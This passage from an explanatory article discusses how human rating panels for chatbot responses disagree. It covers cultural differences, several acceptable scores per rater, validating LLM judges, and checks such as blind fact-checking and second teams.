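Cultural differences could plausibly explain the disagreement, because people differ over swearing and how to answer an insult. But the study had too few raters per region to separate culture from personal taste, and the instructions probably contributed to the disagreement. They contained no examples, because the researchers didn't want to influence the raters. A reply could also get a −1 for bad grammar or for being too general or too long, and raters saw only the toxic message as context. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been about what the labels meant.

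To test the cultural explanation, organisers would compare agreement within each region with agreement between regions, using many more raters. Suppose raters' average scores within a region have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a 1–10 scale. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two regions is about ±3.4 points with three raters in each region, and about ±0.8 points with 30 in each.

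### More than one defensible score

One rater may also find several scores reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three causes of variation in ratings: people interpret the task differently, make careless errors, and have to choose one answer when they would accept more than one.

In symbols, for one response,

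$$O = F(E\theta)$$

where θ gives the share of raters who hold each set of acceptable scores, *E* describes careless errors, *F* describes how people choose one score from a set, and *O* is the distribution of scores they enter. In this invented example, nobody is careless, and raters who would accept both scores pick one at random.

| | Accept only 4 | Accept only 8 | Accept both | Scores entered |
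|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | Half 4s, half 8s |
| Panel 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | Half 4s, half 8s |

Both panels average 6, but the first is deeply divided, while nobody in the second would object to anyone else's score. Guerdan and colleagues prove that collecting a single choice from each rater is not enough to distinguish such cases. If raters in the second panel picked the lower score 80% of the time when in doubt, their average would fall to 4.8 without any change of opinion.

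When more than one score is acceptable, a good automatic judge can look bad. If people tend to choose the lower acceptable score and the judge the higher, they will seem to disagree about responses they see the same way. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, the usual method of checking judges against single choices selected a judge that performed 31% worse than the one selected when raters could mark every reasonable answer.

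Marking every acceptable score is awkward on a ten-point scale, because there are 1,023 possible combinations. Raters can more easily give the score they prefer and the lowest and highest they would accept. Two raters who enter 6 (5–8) and 8 (6–9) disagree much less than two who enter 6 (6–6) and 8 (8–8). The extra questions take time, so they are best kept for a sample or for categories such as humour and personal advice.

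### Error to remove or information to keep

Some researchers treat disagreement as an error that training should remove. Models can be compared only if all raters apply the same standard, which a rubric is meant to set. Much disagreement also comes from raters who didn't check a fact or read to the end. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the problems they found might be partly solved by using trained, well-motivated raters.

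Others want to keep disagreement between raters. Lee and colleagues cite Basile and co-authors' argument that a single "ground truth" hides how complex and subjective human judgements are. They add that forcing people to settle irreconcilable differences can make the ratings less accurate. If half of users find a joke funny and half find it offensive, a panel that trains itself to give the joke a 6 records a score that reflects neither group's opinion.

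Some disagreements between raters come from error and others from different preferences, and it can be hard to tell which. Organisers can show two raters the facts behind a disagreement and each other's reasons, while keeping the original scores on file. A rater who says "I missed that" made an error. If both accept the same facts but still give a 3 and an 8, and do so again some weeks later, they probably want different things from a response. More training could then make their scores agree only by telling one of them what to want.

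The organisers may still be entitled to ask every rater to apply the same rule. For example, a company that has decided its chatbot must never joke about illness can ask this of its raters, as long as it presents the scores as a measure of compliance and not of what users like.

### Checking what agreement can't show

For factual categories, somebody outside the panel should check a random sample of responses against reliable sources, without seeing the scores. The sample has to include high-scoring responses, because a false claim stated confidently would be among them. If the checker finds a serious error in 15 of 60 responses and the panel scored nine of those 15 at 7 or higher, the panel missed 60% of the errors, with an interval of roughly 36% to 80%. When a single rater flags a false claim, someone should look it up rather than let the majority decide.

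Organisers can also test whether their panel trusts confident wording. They take some responses with a known error, write a cautious and an assertive version of each, and randomly assign the two versions to different raters. If the assertive versions score higher for correctness, wording is affecting that score.

Outside experts are useful where raters can't settle a question by checking a source, as in emotional support. The experts should score a sample separately, with at least two seeing each response. When agreement is as low as the clinically trained raters' kappa of 0.40, one expert's opinion is a poor standard for judging anyone else's.

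The organisers can detect local conventions by giving the written rubric to a second team that took no part in the discussions. If each team agrees internally on a criterion but the teams disagree with each other, the first team is probably using unwritten rules. Adding those rules to the rubric may fix the problem. If the teams still rank the models differently, the criterion covers two qualities and should be split. Fifty responses are enough to notice a large gap, but the comparison may miss mistakes that both teams share because they trained in the same profession.

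When raters' values differ, a report should show the full distribution of scores alongside the average. Suppose ten people score two replies to an insult. The first reply gets five 3s and five 8s, and the second gets five 5s and five 6s, so both average 5.5. A developer who wants a reply that offends nobody would choose the second, while a developer who can let users pick a blunter style might offer the first.
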